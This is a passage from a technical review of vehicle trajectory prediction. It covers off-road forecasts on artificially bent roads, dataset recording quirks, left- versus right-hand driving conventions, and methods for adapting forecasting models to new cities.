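The nearest-neighbour model had the largest rise. It forecasts by looking up similar recorded tracks, so it depends most directly on memory. LaneGCN had the smallest rise of the three strongest models. Ye and colleagues attribute this to its extensive use of the relative positions of centrelines, which already provides some of the benefit of Frenet coordinates.

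Harder scenes are an unlikely explanation for the rises, because the Frenet versions of the same models did almost as well on the unseen roads as on the seen ones. On familiar roads, switching to Frenet coordinates raised the three strongest models' errors by only 1% to 2%. The absolute benefit on the unseen roads was modest, however, with errors falling by 12 cm for HiVT and 3 cm for LaneGCN. The paper reports results for only one division of the scenes and does not report how much they vary between training runs, so LaneGCN's improvement may be noise.

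All ten domains also came from the same two cities and the same recording fleet. The increases for the stronger models are similar to those Navarro and colleagues found for two of their four transformers when they held out unusual layouts in the Waymo data.

### Bending the road ahead

Bahari and colleagues changed the roads themselves. They started with recorded Argoverse scenes and shifted the map sideways ahead of the target vehicle, so that a point at distance *x* ahead and *y* to the side moved to

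(*x*, *y* + *f*(*x* − 5))

The function *f* is zero for negative inputs, so the road behind the vehicle and the first 5 m ahead of it stay the same. One version of *f* makes a single bend, another makes two bends in opposite directions, and a third makes the road snake from side to side.

One of their single bends follows *f*(*x*) = 0.002*x*³ for its first 10 m and then continues straight at the angle it has reached. A map point 15 m ahead moves 2 m sideways, and one 25 m ahead moves 8 m. A vehicle travelling at 10 m/s would reach the second point in 2.5 seconds, within the three-second forecast. A forecast that ignored the bend would put the vehicle 8 m from the centre of its lane.

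A forecast off the road would be reasonable if the vehicle were going too fast to take the bend. Bahari and colleagues therefore calculated the highest safe speed from the radius *R* of the tightest bend, the friction *μ* between tyre and road, and gravity *g*:

*v* = √(*μgR*)

With their friction value of 0.7 and a radius of 30 m, the speed limit is about 14 m/s, or 52 km/h. They slowed the past motion of any vehicle above this limit. A simple rule-based model that follows the lane stayed on the road in almost every altered scene, which confirms that a vehicle could follow these roads.

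For each scene and model, a search program tried different bends and kept the one that put the most forecast points off the road. The table shows the share of scenes in which at least one forecast point was off the road.

| Model | Recorded roads | Single bend | Double bend | Snaking road | Worst of all types |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DATF | 2% | 77% | 76% | 80% | 82% |
| WIMP | 1% | 46% | 50% | 58% | 63% |
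| LaneGCN | 1% | 40% | 60% | 62% | 66% |
| Rule-based lane following | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

These are worst-case rates. A model that fails on 66% of scenes after a search for the most damaging bend will fail on a much smaller share of ordinary new streets. With the gentlest alterations, LaneGCN's failure rate was 8%. The bends that made LaneGCN fail also led to off-road forecasts from WIMP in 61% of cases and from DATF in 82%.

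Bahari and colleagues also looked for real roads that resembled their altered ones. They sampled maps of New York, Paris, Hong Kong and New Mexico and found places in all four where LaneGCN's forecasts left the road. Such failures can therefore happen on real layouts, but the paper gives no failure rate for these places.

Training LaneGCN for ten more rounds on a mixture of recorded and altered scenes reduced its off-road rate from 66% to 46%, with no loss of accuracy on the recorded roads.

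### Possible causes of the off-road forecasts

In most training scenes, a vehicle's past motion is enough to predict its future path. A car on a straight road usually continues straight, and a car halfway through a bend is already turning. Bahari and colleagues suspect that models therefore learn to extend the past motion and make little use of the map. The altered scenes expose this because the bend begins after the observed motion ends.

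Hallgarten and colleagues tested this explanation by hiding the target's past motion, both in training and in use. They also built a wrapper, a layer of software around an existing model, that converts the scene to Frenet coordinates and converts the forecasts back. The table shows the total probability each model assigned to forecasts that leave the road.

| Model | Off-road, recorded roads | Off-road, double bend | minFDE, recorded roads (m) |
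|---|---|---|---|
| LaneGCN | 0.7% | 63.9% | 1.08 |
| LaneGCN, past motion hidden | 1.0% | 68.6% | 1.67 |
| LaneGCN, Frenet wrapper | 1.1% | 3.5% | 1.23 |
| MultiPath++ | 1.7% | 67.1% | 1.40 |
| MultiPath++, past motion hidden | 1.8% | 73.8% | 2.03 |
| MultiPath++, Frenet wrapper | 1.2% | 3.7% | 1.47 |

Hiding the past motion made off-road forecasts slightly more common, so extending that motion was probably not the whole problem. Hiding it in only half of the training scenes made little difference. The models may also have learned which road shapes occur in Pittsburgh and Miami, and so have had trouble interpreting a map with a different shape.

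The wrapper removed over 90% of the off-road probability, but the test suits it unusually well. Bahari and colleagues altered the scenes by bending the lanes, and the conversion to Frenet coordinates straightens them again, so the model receives nearly the same scene as before. The result is weaker evidence of how the wrapper would perform at unfamiliar junctions, where the difficulty is working out which lane a driver will take. The wrapper also raised LaneGCN's error on the recorded roads by 15%.

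Staying on the road is also easier than making an accurate forecast. Hallgarten and colleagues tested a formula that forecasts motion along the lane using a few fixed accelerations. On the double bend it left the road less often than the networks with the wrapper, but on recorded roads its minFDE was 3.7 m. Even with the wrapper, LaneGCN's most likely forecast ended more than 2 m from the expected end point in 70% of the double-bend scenes, compared with 54% of the recorded scenes. The expected end point on an altered road comes from bending the recorded path, so it is an estimate of what a driver would do.

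Newer models still have the problem. *A Multi-Loss Strategy for Vehicle Trajectory Prediction* (2024) applied the altered-road test to AutoBot and Wayformer, trained on data from nuScenes and Argoverse 2. Off-road scores were 2.4 to 6 times as high on altered roads as on the originals. A training penalty for leaving the road lowered the scores on altered roads by 15% to 59%. These figures are averages over many alterations, so they are not comparable with Bahari and colleagues' worst-case rates.

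### The straight-lane bias in nuScenes

About 75% of the scenes in nuScenes show straight driving, according to *CausalVAD*, and vehicles in straight lanes nearly always continue straight. A model can therefore learn to predict straight motion from the shape of the lane alone, which the paper calls inertia bias.

In the paper's example, a bus starts to move from the next lane into the space ahead of the autonomous vehicle. The baseline system, a small version of VAD, combines information about the bus and the map before it plans a path. The straight lane dominates the combined information, so the system misses the bus's sideways movement, plans to continue straight and risks a collision.

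An invented calculation shows why the bias is hard to notice in average scores. Suppose 2% of vehicles in straight lanes are about to change lanes, and a slight sideways drift is ten times as common among them as among the rest. The probability that a drifting vehicle will change lanes is

(0.02 × 10) / (0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 1) = 17%

A model that uses only the lane gives 2%. Staying in the lane is the most likely forecast under either probability, and it is usually right, but only the higher probability gives a planner a reason to leave more room.

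The lane is a real influence on motion rather than a purely spurious feature, but the model gives it so much weight that it fails to use evidence from the vehicle itself. The only evidence for this mechanism is one scene and a picture of the model's attention weights.

The paper also compares straight and turning scenes. The baseline's planned path was on average 0.75 m from the human driver's in straight scenes and 1.07 m in turning scenes, as expected if it had learned mostly from straight driving. However, its collision rate was higher in straight scenes (0.48%) than in turning scenes (0.29%). Rare hazards such as the bus cutting in may contribute to this, but the paper does not analyse them separately.

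### Quirks of the recording process

A dataset also reflects how its makers recorded it. Yao, Goehring and Reichardt (2025) point out in *Beyond In-Distribution Performance* that even the hidden test scenes of a public competition share sensors, map format, processing and selection rules with the training scenes. A model can therefore rely on any of these without lowering its competition score. The table shows some of the differences they list between the two largest datasets.

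| | Argoverse 2 | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Observed past | 5 s | 1.1 s |
| Lane boundaries in the map | All lanes | Missing inside junctions |
| Labels for lanes inside junctions | Yes | No |
| Scored agents per scene | 1 | Up to 8 |
| Recording vehicle can be a scored agent | No | Yes |
| Scored agent visible throughout | Yes | Not guaranteed |

#### Sampling rate

Argoverse 2 and Waymo contain ten positions per second and ETH-UCY contains 2.5, according to *Intention-aware Denoising Diffusion Model for Trajectory Prediction* (2024). A person walking at 1.4 m/s moves 14 cm between samples at the faster rate and 56 cm at the slower one. A network trained at the faster rate that receives only the distance between samples would overestimate speed fourfold at the slower rate unless the input were adjusted.

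#### Sensor noise and tracking errors

A car has to estimate positions as it drives, but the makers of public datasets can clean up the tracks afterwards. In *Mind the Noise*, Salehi, Lusvarghi and colleagues (2026) measured how much a model depends on this cleaning. They took DeMo++, one of the ten best models on the Argoverse 2 leaderboard, and added random errors to the positions it received. The smaller errors represented those from the car's own sensors. The larger ones represented errors in positions that other vehicles send by radio, which are less accurate because they depend on the sender's satellite positioning.

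| Typical radio position error | minADE (m) | minFDE (m) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original data) | 0.61 | 1.12 | 12.0% |
| 0.1 m | 0.95 | 1.48 | 17.6% |
| 0.5 m | 1.30 | 1.86 | 22.9% |
| 2.0 m | 2.37 | 3.29 | 32.1% |

The samples are only a tenth of a second apart, so independent errors of just 10 cm in two successive positions produce a typical error of 1.4 m/s in the speed calculated from them. The simulated radio errors changed the positions but not the recorded speeds, so the two inputs contradicted each other, which rarely happens in cleaned data.

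Real errors are probably smoother than this. *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Forecasting from Imperfect Tracking* (2026), a study of pedestrians, notes that tracking software carries errors over from one moment to the next. If a track is 10 cm too far left now, it will probably be about 10 cm too far left at the next sample, which affects the apparent speed much less. Salehi and colleagues' figures may therefore overstate the effect of small errors. The pedestrian study also warns that a model trained on one tracker's output can learn that tracker's particular errors.

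#### Annotation and selection

*Training Trajectory Predictors Without Ground-Truth Data* (2025) found unnatural oscillations in the position, speed and heading of the reference tracks in KITTI, an older driving dataset. Models trained on tracks from the paper's own estimation method made better forecasts than those trained on the reference tracks.

Whether an agent is selected for scoring can also depend on what it does next. Suppose 5% of cars on a road turn off it, and a dataset keeps every car that turns but only one in ten of the others. Turning cars then make up 5/(5 + 9.5) = 34% of the scored agents. A model trained on these agents will forecast far too many turns on the same road in ordinary traffic. The Argoverse 2 rule that a scored agent must stay visible has a similar effect, since it excludes cars that are about to drive out of range.

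How scenes are selected for a dataset can also affect when manoeuvres occur in the recordings. Yao and colleagues found that vehicles in the Waymo data depart more from steady straight motion in the 4.1 seconds after the usual 1.1-second history than in the 4.1 seconds after a five-second history. The dataset's makers had searched for difficult behaviour, and much of it occurs soon after the standard observation period ends. A model could learn to expect a manoeuvre at that fixed time in the recording, which has no equivalent in real driving.

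### How a model can recognise a dataset

When developers pool several datasets, a quirk such as a missing junction label or a short history can be enough to identify which one a scene came from. Yao and colleagues removed such differences by using the same history length, forecast length, map elements and number of scored agents for both datasets. The datasets still differed in map detail and in noise, which the team had previously found to be lower in the Waymo data.

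A single track can be enough to detect a difference in noise between datasets. A five-second track sampled ten times per second contains 50 positions. If the car moves steadily and the errors are independent, those positions are enough to estimate the typical error size to within about 15%. A network could then easily distinguish a dataset with 2 cm errors from one with 4 cm errors.

If people behave differently in each dataset, a model can lower its training error by recognising which dataset an example came from. Suppose 30% of the scored cars turn in a dataset with noisy tracks and 10% turn in one with smooth tracks. A model trained on both can learn to forecast more turns when the tracks are noisy, a shortcut much like the one in Liu and colleagues' noise experiment. Better tracking software would smooth the tracks, so the model would forecast fewer turns even if the traffic had not changed.

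No published study seems to measure how accurately a network can identify a driving dataset from its tracks alone, so the argument relies on known differences between datasets. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-domain Trajectory Prediction with CTP-Net*, tried to remove such differences by training a pedestrian model together with a discriminator, a second network trained to identify which of two sets of recordings a track came from. The pedestrian model learns to represent tracks so that the discriminator cannot identify their source. Like Liu and colleagues' invariance penalty, this training can also remove real local differences in how people walk.

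## Local driving conventions and how models adapt to them

Local driving conventions differ between places, but they causally affect how vehicles move, unlike spurious features such as the number of cars in a distant car park. When Sweden switched from driving on the left to driving on the right on 3 September 1967, drivers across the country changed sides.

The gap drivers keep, their usual speed, and their habits of yielding and turning also affect how vehicles move, and they vary by place. For example, in a "Pittsburgh left", the first driver waiting to turn left turns before the oncoming traffic when the light turns green. *Learning to Drive Anywhere* (2023) cites this custom, the rule of priority to the right, and a list of countries by driving side.

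### Ignoring a convention or fixing it

Suppose a model forecasts where cars drive relative to the middle of an unmarked two-way road. Cars keep 1.75 m to the right of it in some countries and 1.75 m to the left in others. If 80% of the training scenes come from right-hand traffic, the single forecast with the smallest squared error is 0.8 × 1.75 − 0.2 × 1.75 = 1.05 m to the right.

| Model | Error in right-hand traffic | Error in left-hand traffic |
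|---|---|---|
| Ignores the convention and averages | 0.70 m | 2.80 m |
| Always forecasts the right-hand side | 0 m | 3.50 m |
| Receives the local convention as an input | 0 m | 0 m |

The first model is wrong everywhere, and the second fails abroad. A model that returns six forecasts could put some on each side of the road, but those on the wrong side would take up some of the six slots and probability needed for realistic alternatives.

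*Physically constrained short-term vehicle trajectory forecasting with naive semantic maps* (2020) shows forecasts that end on the wrong side of the road. The paper attributes these errors to training data from places with both left-hand and right-hand traffic, which its model could not distinguish. It presents example images but does not test this explanation.

Some conventions are easier to supply to a model than others. A map with lane directions shows which side people drive on and may include speed limits. The usual gap between cars is not on the map, but a few minutes of traffic can reveal it. Yielding habits take longer to observe because they appear only when two people want the same space.

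### Mirroring a scene

A model trained on right-hand traffic can forecast left-hand traffic if a program mirrors the scene first and mirrors the forecast afterwards. With *x* pointing forward from the vehicle and *y* to its left, the reflection *M* is

*M*(*x*, *y*) = (*x*, −*y*)

Mirroring a scene also changes the sign of headings and turning rates, and swaps labels such as "left-turn lane" and "right-turn lane". If *f* is the original model, *s* is a scene with left-hand traffic and *M* is the mirroring operation, the forecast is *M f*(*M s*).

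The car in the first section's example turns left through (5, 0), (10, 1) and (12, 4). Mirroring its path gives a right turn through (5, 0), (10, −1) and (12, −4). A left turn in right-hand traffic crosses the path of oncoming cars, as does a right turn in left-hand traffic, so the mirrored driver still has to wait for a gap. Mirroring preserves other rules less well.

| Rule in a right-hand country | After mirroring | Does it hold in left-hand traffic? |
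|---|---|---|
| Keep right | Keep left | Yes |
| Left turns cross oncoming traffic | Right turns cross oncoming traffic | Yes |
| Go anticlockwise round a roundabout | Go clockwise | Yes |
| Give way to the right at unmarked junctions (Germany) | Give way to the left | Not in Australia, where drivers also give way to the right |
| Turn right at a red light after stopping (most of the United States) | Turn left at a red light | Not in Britain |
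| Pittsburgh left | Turn right ahead of oncoming traffic | Only if local drivers have the same custom |
| Usual speeds and gaps | The same speeds and gaps | Only if local drivers have the same habits |

The last row follows from the geometry. For any two points *a* and *b*, ‖*Ma* − *Mb*‖ = ‖*a* − *b*‖, so a reflection preserves every distance and speed. A model trained in Boston and mirrored for Singapore would put cars on the correct side of the road but still space them as Boston drivers do.

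Mirroring can also do harm when it is used only to get more data. *How would surround vehicles move?* (2018) flipped freeway trajectories to enlarge its training set, which turned left cut-ins into right cut-ins and vice versa. The recordings contain 8 left cut-ins and 19 right, and flipping all of them gives 27 of each. Flipping reduces overfitting, but it also removes any real difference between the two sides, such as one caused by a rule about overtaking.

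A useful experiment would be to train a model on Boston scenes and test it on other Boston scenes, both as recorded and mirrored. Unlike a comparison between real cities, mirroring would change the driving side while keeping the speeds, gaps, road shapes and sensors the same, so a rise in error could only come from the change of side.

### Training on one side and testing on the other

nuScenes includes traffic on both sides of the road, but its standard protocol trains and tests on both Boston and Singapore, as *CityGen* (2026) points out. Itkina and Kochenderfer (2022), in *Interpretable Self-Aware Neural Networks for Robust Trajectory Prediction*, separated the cities. They trained a model called CoverNet, which chooses among 64 fixed paths, on 8,110 examples from two Singapore neighbourhoods. They then tested it on 2,186 other examples from Singapore and 364 from Boston.

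| Error of the most likely forecast over six seconds | Singapore (left) | Boston (right) | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average displacement | 4.73 m | 6.11 m | 29% |
| Final displacement | 10.59 m | 13.46 m | 27% |

Navarro and colleagues cite Itkina and Kochenderfer's work as an example of a test across driving sides, but the road layouts also changed. To get unfamiliar map structures, Itkina and Kochenderfer excluded Singapore scenes whose descriptions mentioned a roundabout or a big street, and chose Boston scenes whose descriptions mentioned a roundabout. The 27–29% rise is the combined effect of the driving side, the roundabouts and everything else that differs between the cities.

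A change in speed can have a larger effect. When the same model was trained on slow vehicles and tested on faster ones, its average error rose by 65%, from 4.33 m to 7.13 m. Part of this increase is unavoidable, because distance errors grow with speed.

Itkina and Kochenderfer mainly wanted a model to recognise unfamiliar scenes. Their version of CoverNet calculates how much training evidence supports a forecast, with separate values for the target's past motion, the map and the neighbours. When given one random scene from each city, it assigned more evidence to the Singapore scene 84% of the time. Disagreement among ten separately trained models identified the Singapore scene only 55% of the time, but those models' ordinary confidence scores identified it 78% of the time. Here, too, their CoverNet model may have been detecting roundabouts. A vehicle could use a signal of unfamiliarity to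 drive more cautiously until its model has adapted.

Results for planners also suggest that the driving side explains only part of the loss in performance. *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving* (2026) trained a camera-based planner, SparseDrive, only on Boston data and tested it in three Singapore districts. Its collision rate was 0.10% in Queenstown and 0.51% in Holland Village. Traffic keeps left in both districts, so something other than the driving side must explain the fivefold difference.

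*Don't Test Where You Trained* (2026) found that planners usually scored higher at places that a training drive had passed through, even within a single city. A planner can therefore lose accuracy at an unfamiliar junction where traffic drives on the same side of the road as in training. Singapore, the only city in the paper's data where traffic drives on the left, makes up a different share of the scenes in each of the paper's two splits, which makes the splits harder to compare.

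### Learning the side of the road from a map

The clearest example of a driving-side error comes from a driving policy, a model that chooses a vehicle's own movements. In *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) trained policies to imitate recorded drivers in one city and ran them in a simulation of another. In one Boston scene, a policy trained on Singapore drivers controlled four vehicles. One drifted left into the oncoming lane and hit another head-on after 3.6 seconds. By the end of the scene, three had collided and none had reached its goal.

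Wang and colleagues' remedy, NOMAD, adapts a policy to a new city without recordings from there. It builds a simulator from the city's map, speed limits and approximate traffic density, then fills it with copies of the policy. Each vehicle gains 1 point for reaching its goal and loses 0.75 each for colliding and leaving the road. A penalty for departing from the original policy helps keep the movements human-like. Training took a billion simulated steps, or 72 hours on one graphics processor.

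| Policy, tested in Singapore | Reached the goal | Realism score |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation of Boston drivers | 42% | 0.680 |
| Imitation of Singapore drivers, 3,200 scenes | 55% | 0.701 |
| Boston policy after practice on Singapore's map | 87–94% | 0.757–0.770 |
| Recorded drivers, converted to the policy's set of moves | 88% | 0.806 |

The realism score compares speeds, accelerations, interactions and road-keeping with those of recorded drivers. The third row gives ranges because it covers several versions of the policy, and the versions that reached more goals were slightly less realistic.

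A policy trained on Singapore drivers (second row) still failed in 45% of runs, so most of the Boston policy's 58% failure rate (first row) cannot be due to the change of city. The small training set and the weaknesses of imitation must account for much of it. Most of the Boston policy's failures involved leaving the road or running out of time, and only 4% of its runs included a collision. In the other direction, collisions occurred in 11% of runs before adaptation and about 3% afterwards.

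The Boston policy needed the new city's map to improve substantially in Singapore. When Wang and colleagues gave it extra practice in Boston instead, it improved much less. Adding 3,200 recorded Singapore scenes to the training improved performance only modestly over NOMAD.

Training on maps of places that drive on the left may not always be necessary. *TerraZero* (2026) trained a policy entirely in simulation, without recorded human driving. A version trained only on American maps scored 0.747 for realism in Singapore, while a version whose training included Singapore scored 0.748. The paper attributes this to rewarding the policy for progress along whatever road it was on, and to training it with varied vehicle dynamics. The policy could therefore learn to follow the direction of the lanes, which works on either side of the road. Wang and colleagues' policies were first trained to imitate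 drivers who all kept to one side, which may be why they kept to that side abroad. The two projects differ in too many other ways to confirm this.

These results concern a vehicle's own driving. Forecasting is harder because a policy can succeed by taking any safe route to its goal, but a forecast has to match what a particular person does. In Wang and colleagues' main tests, the policy also controlled every moving vehicle, so it did not have to cope with local drivers' habits. They acknowledge that a map does not capture local driving culture. They also describe an earlier system, LLaDA, in which a language model reads a place's traffic code and corrects plans that violate it. They think this works for explicit rules but not for behaviour the code leaves out.

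### The separation-distance experiment

Maps and traffic codes don't record some habits, such as the distance people keep from each other. Liu and colleagues tested whether a model could learn this distance separately from the general rules of motion. They used the ORCA simulator to generate trajectories of people crossing a circle while avoiding each other. The three training sets had minimum gaps of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 m, with 10,000 trajectories each. The test gaps included 0.4 m, which is within the training range, and gaps of 0.6 m or more, which are outside it.

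The table shows the average displacement error in metres over five training runs.

| Model | Training gaps | 0.4 m | 0.6 m | 0.7 m | 0.8 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (ERM) | 0.113 | 0.112 | 0.192 | 0.246 | 0.309 |
| Invariance penalty alone | 0.115 | 0.114 | 0.191 | 0.245 | 0.309 |
| Separate style encoder | 0.063 | 0.070 | 0.112 | 0.169 | 0.242 |
| Style encoder and invariance penalty | 0.065 | 0.069 | 0.107 | 0.156 | 0.221 |

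The invariance penalty alone made no difference, because it tends to discard the gap. The style encoder reduced the error by 44% even at the familiar gaps. The ordinary model's problem therefore extended beyond new places, because it had averaged three conventions instead of distinguishing them.

Outside the training range, the benefit of the version with both components fell from 44% at a gap of 0.6 m to 28% at 0.8 m. A model trained on gaps of 0.3 m and 0.5 m can interpolate to 0.4 m much more easily than it can extrapolate to 0.8 m. The penalty became useful once the style had its own encoder, lowering the error by a further 0.021 m at the largest gap.

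#### How the model separates style

The network has two encoders. The first, φ, reads a person's past path *x*, and the second, ψ, reads a longer recording *o* from the same place, in which people have already passed each other. A small network *f*, the style modulator, combines the results, and the decoder *g* produces the forecast *ŷ*:

*z* = φ(*x*)

*c* = ψ(*o*)

*ŷ* = *g*(*z* + *f*(*z*, *c*))

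The second encoder is necessary because the past path may end before the person meets anyone, and the path of someone walking alone does not show how much distance they keep from others. This encoder also makes the comparison in the table somewhat unequal, because the models that have it receive a sample of local behaviour that the other two do not. They need at least one suitable recording from a new place before they can forecast there.

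A contrastive loss trains the style encoder to produce similar outputs for recordings from the same place and different outputs for recordings from different places. A small extra network turns each style vector into another vector *p*. For recordings *i* and *j* from the same place, the loss is

*L* = −log [ exp(sim(*p_i*, *p_j*)/τ) / Σ_k exp(sim(*p_i*, *p_k*)/τ) ]

Here sim is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point in the same direction. The sum covers *j* and the recordings from other places, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Suppose τ = 0.5 and recording *i* has a similarity of 0.9 to its partner *j* and 0.2 and 0.1 to two recordings from elsewhere. The loss is −log(6.05/8.76) = 0.37. If the similarity to *j* were only 0.2, the loss would be 1.04. The method requires knowing which recordings come from the same place, but not what the local convention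 is or how many conventions exist.

Liu and colleagues first trained φ and the decoder with the invariance penalty, then the style encoder with the contrastive loss. Finally, they froze φ and trained the remaining parts together on the forecasting error and the contrastive loss.

#### Adapting to a gap of 0.6 m

To adapt the model to a new place, the researchers adjusted only the modulator *f*, using between one and six batches of 64 samples. Adjusting it with two batches (128 samples) matched the accuracy of updating the style encoder, modulator and decoder together with five (320 samples). With only one batch, updating all three made the forecasts worse on average, because 64 samples were too few to determine so many weights.

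A further step reduced the error again without changing any weights. The program passes a forecast back through the style encoder, compares its style with that of a local reference recording, and adjusts the network's internal description of the scene to bring the two styles closer. It repeats this three times. In an example with two people, the forecast moved towards the true path when the reference showed the correct gap between people, and towards a smaller gap when the reference came from people who kept one.

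Liu and colleagues also tried the method on the Stanford Drone Dataset, a set of overhead recordings of a university campus. They divided the data by type of road user and speed, and adjusting the style module again required fewer samples than adjusting the whole network. Their opening figure illustrates style with a change from right-hand to left-hand traffic, but they did not include such a change in any of their experiments. Their single style encoder would have to represent both the side of the road traffic uses and the distance between people, and they suggest separating these in future work.

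### Adding small modules to an existing model

Liu and colleagues' design requires a special architecture from the start. Kothari, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Motion Style Transfer*, from the same university, add small modules to a model that someone has already trained. They freeze the original weights *W* of a layer and place a pair of narrow matrices, *A* and *B*, beside them. If *h* is the layer's input, its new output is

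*h*′ = *W h* + *B A h*

*B* starts at zero, so the model's forecasts are initially unchanged. Training then adjusts only *A* and *B*. If *h* contains 512 numbers, *W* has 512 × 512 = 262,144 weights. With a rank of 3, *A* has 3 rows and *B* has 3 columns, so they add 2 × 3 × 512 = 3,072 weights, about 1.2% of the number in *W*. The small rank limits the update to a few directions, which assumes that a change of style involves only a few factors.

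In one test, Kothari and colleagues used the Stanford recordings to adapt a pedestrian model to cyclists. In another, they adapted a pedestrian model to an intersection that was not in its training data, using inD, a set of drone recordings of German intersections. The table shows the final error of the best of 20 forecasts, in image pixels.

| Method | Cyclists, 10 samples | Cyclists, 30 samples | New intersection, 10 samples | New intersection, 30 samples |
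|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 58 | 58 | 33 | 33 |
| Updating the whole model | 57.3 | 46.3 | 27.9 | 23.2 |
| Updating the encoder only | 51.9 | 43.1 | 28.1 | 21.1 |
| Small added modules | 50.0 | 41.7 | 25.2 | 20.4 |

With 30 samples, the added modules reduced the error by 28% for cyclists and 38% at the new intersection. Their advantage over updating the encoder was much smaller, and with 30 samples at the intersection it was within the variation between runs. The data requirement is also larger than the table shows, because Kothari and colleagues used another 80 cyclist trajectories, and 40 pedestrian trajectories for the intersection, as validation data to choose the best version of each model.

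A third test used car data from Lyft's Level 5 project. The model trained on most of a route and then adapted to a section it had not seen. It then drove for 25 seconds in a simulation where the other road users repeated their recorded movements. With 8 batches of 64 frames, the error was 29.4 m with the added modules and 41.8 m after updating the whole model. With 36 batches, the errors were 25.1 m and 31.8 m. Without the limit on the modules' rank, the error with 8 batches was 42.4 m, so the low rank was important.

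The modules have to go in the right part of the network. Kothari and colleagues built a version with separate encoders for the scene and past motion, and adapted it with 20 samples. When the change was from cars to trucks at the same intersection, modules in the motion encoder worked best, and modules in the scene encoder made the forecasts worse than no adaptation. For pedestrians at a new intersection, the reverse was true. A person had to decide which part to adapt, which requires knowing what has changed. That may be clear when traffic drives on the other side of the road, but it is less clear when all anyone knows is that the model performs badly in a new city.

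None of these tests involved a change of country, but *RoCA* (2025) adapted planners between Boston and Singapore and scored them on scenes where the vehicle had to turn. The table shows the average distance in metres between the path planned by a small version of SparseDrive and the human driver's path.

| Training | Boston to Singapore | Singapore to Boston |
|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 1.061 | 1.014 |
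| Ordinary fine-tuning on recorded paths | 0.785 | 0.671 |
| RoCA without recorded paths | 0.800 | 0.688 |
| RoCA with recorded paths | 0.701 | 0.511 |

Adaptation without recorded paths lowered the error by 25% in one direction and 32% in the other, almost as much as fine-tuning on recorded paths. It also produced lower collision rates than fine-tuning in both directions. But the planner works from camera images, so part of the gain may come from adjusting to how the new city looks. The table does not separate this from learning how people drive there.

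### Training a model to adapt quickly

The methods above choose in advance which weights to update. Meta-learning instead looks for starting weights from which a short update works well. A widely used version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), dates from 2017 and repeats four steps:

1. Choose a training place *e* and take a small sample of its scenes.
2. Update a copy of the model on that sample.
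3. Measure the copy's error on other scenes from the same place.
4. Change the original starting weights so that the updated copy would have done better.

If θ stands for the starting weights, η for the size of the update, *ℓ_e* for the error on the small sample and *L_e* for the error on the other scenes, the quantity to minimise is

Σ_e *L_e*(θ − η ∇*ℓ_e*(θ))

Pooled training minimises Σ_e *L_e*(θ), the error before any local update. In the road example, it settles on a forecast 1.05 m to the right, while meta-learning can favour weights that let a few local scenes move the forecast to either side. Some versions of meta-learning also learn a separate step size for each weight, so a weight related to stopping distance could stay almost fixed while one related to the usual gap changes quickly.

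Kothari and colleagues point out that such methods need several training environments, whereas their modules can be added to any trained model. That requirement is hard to meet for driving conventions, because a dataset such as nuScenes has only two cities, one for each driving side. Waymo's six cities all have right-hand traffic, so training on them would not prepare a model for left-hand traffic. Neither Kothari and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues compared their methods with a meta-learned model, so their results do not show which approach needs less local data.

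### Learning from the traffic around the vehicle

A vehicle can also adapt its prediction model as it drives. If it forecasts another car's path six seconds ahead, it has usually observed the actual path six seconds later. It can store the scene and the forecast, then update the model using the difference between the forecast and the observed path, without anyone labelling the data. However, the first correction comes only after those six seconds, during which a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h covers 83 m.

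*Transferable and Adaptable Driving Behavior Prediction* (2022) cites an online method that updates a network's weights with the extended Kalman filter, a standard tool for revising an estimate as measurements arrive. The filter treats the weights as uncertain quantities and each observed path as a measurement. It changes the weights more when they are uncertain and less when the measurement is noisy.

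The principle is easiest to see with a single quantity. Suppose a model starts with an average following gap of 2.0 seconds, with a variance of 0.09, and individual drivers vary around their local average with a variance of 0.36. If the vehicle observes a driver keeping a gap of 1.4 seconds, the filter moves the estimate by a fraction

*K* = 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.36) = 0.2

of the difference, from 2.0 to 1.88 seconds. After twelve drivers with an average gap of 1.4 seconds, the estimate is 1.55 seconds.

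This calculation assumes that the twelve drivers are independent examples of local behaviour. If they were all in the same queue behind a slow lorry, they had the same reason for keeping close and provide little more information than one driver. The filter would still move the estimate to 1.55 seconds, and the model would forecast too-short gaps on the open road.

There is usually enough data to adapt a model. Twenty moving vehicles, each supplying a new six-second path every six seconds, provide 200 examples a minute, more than Liu and colleagues needed to adapt their style module. But those examples come from one street at one time of day, perhaps during roadworks or the school run. As in Argoverse 2, they also leave out road users who go out of view, so the model can learn to forecast too few turns.

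In Liu and colleagues' reference test, a recording with the wrong gap shifted the forecast towards that gap, which shows this risk on a small scale. Updating only a few weights reduces the damage but does not prevent it. A developer could also collect examples from several streets and times before each update, penalise large departures from the original weights, as NOMAD does, and check the updated model on stored scenes from other places before using it.

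The 2026 study of SparseDrive, *Coordinating Perception and Planning for Test-Time Adaptation in End-to-End Driving*, indicates how much a planner might gain from adapting during use. The version trained only in Boston had a path error of 0.61 m and a collision rate of 0.01% in that city.

| Singapore district | Path error before → after | Excess over Boston removed | Collision rate before → after |
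|---|---|---|---|
| Holland Village | 1.32 m → 1.25 m | 10% | 0.51% → 0.47% |
| One-North | 1.06 m → 0.90 m | 36% | 0.45% → 0.25% |
| Queenstown | 1.08 m → 0.98 m | 21% | 0.10% → 0.06% |

Adaptation reduced the additional path error in all three districts, but by at most 36%. It helped least in Holland Village, where the planner's error was largest before adaptation. As with RoCA, the planner uses camera images, so the figures do not measure how much of the improvement came from learning Singapore's driving conventions.

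## How much accuracy is lost in new cities and countries

Tests of models that receive tracks instead of camera images show more directly how well forecasts transfer than the planner tests between Boston and Singapore do.

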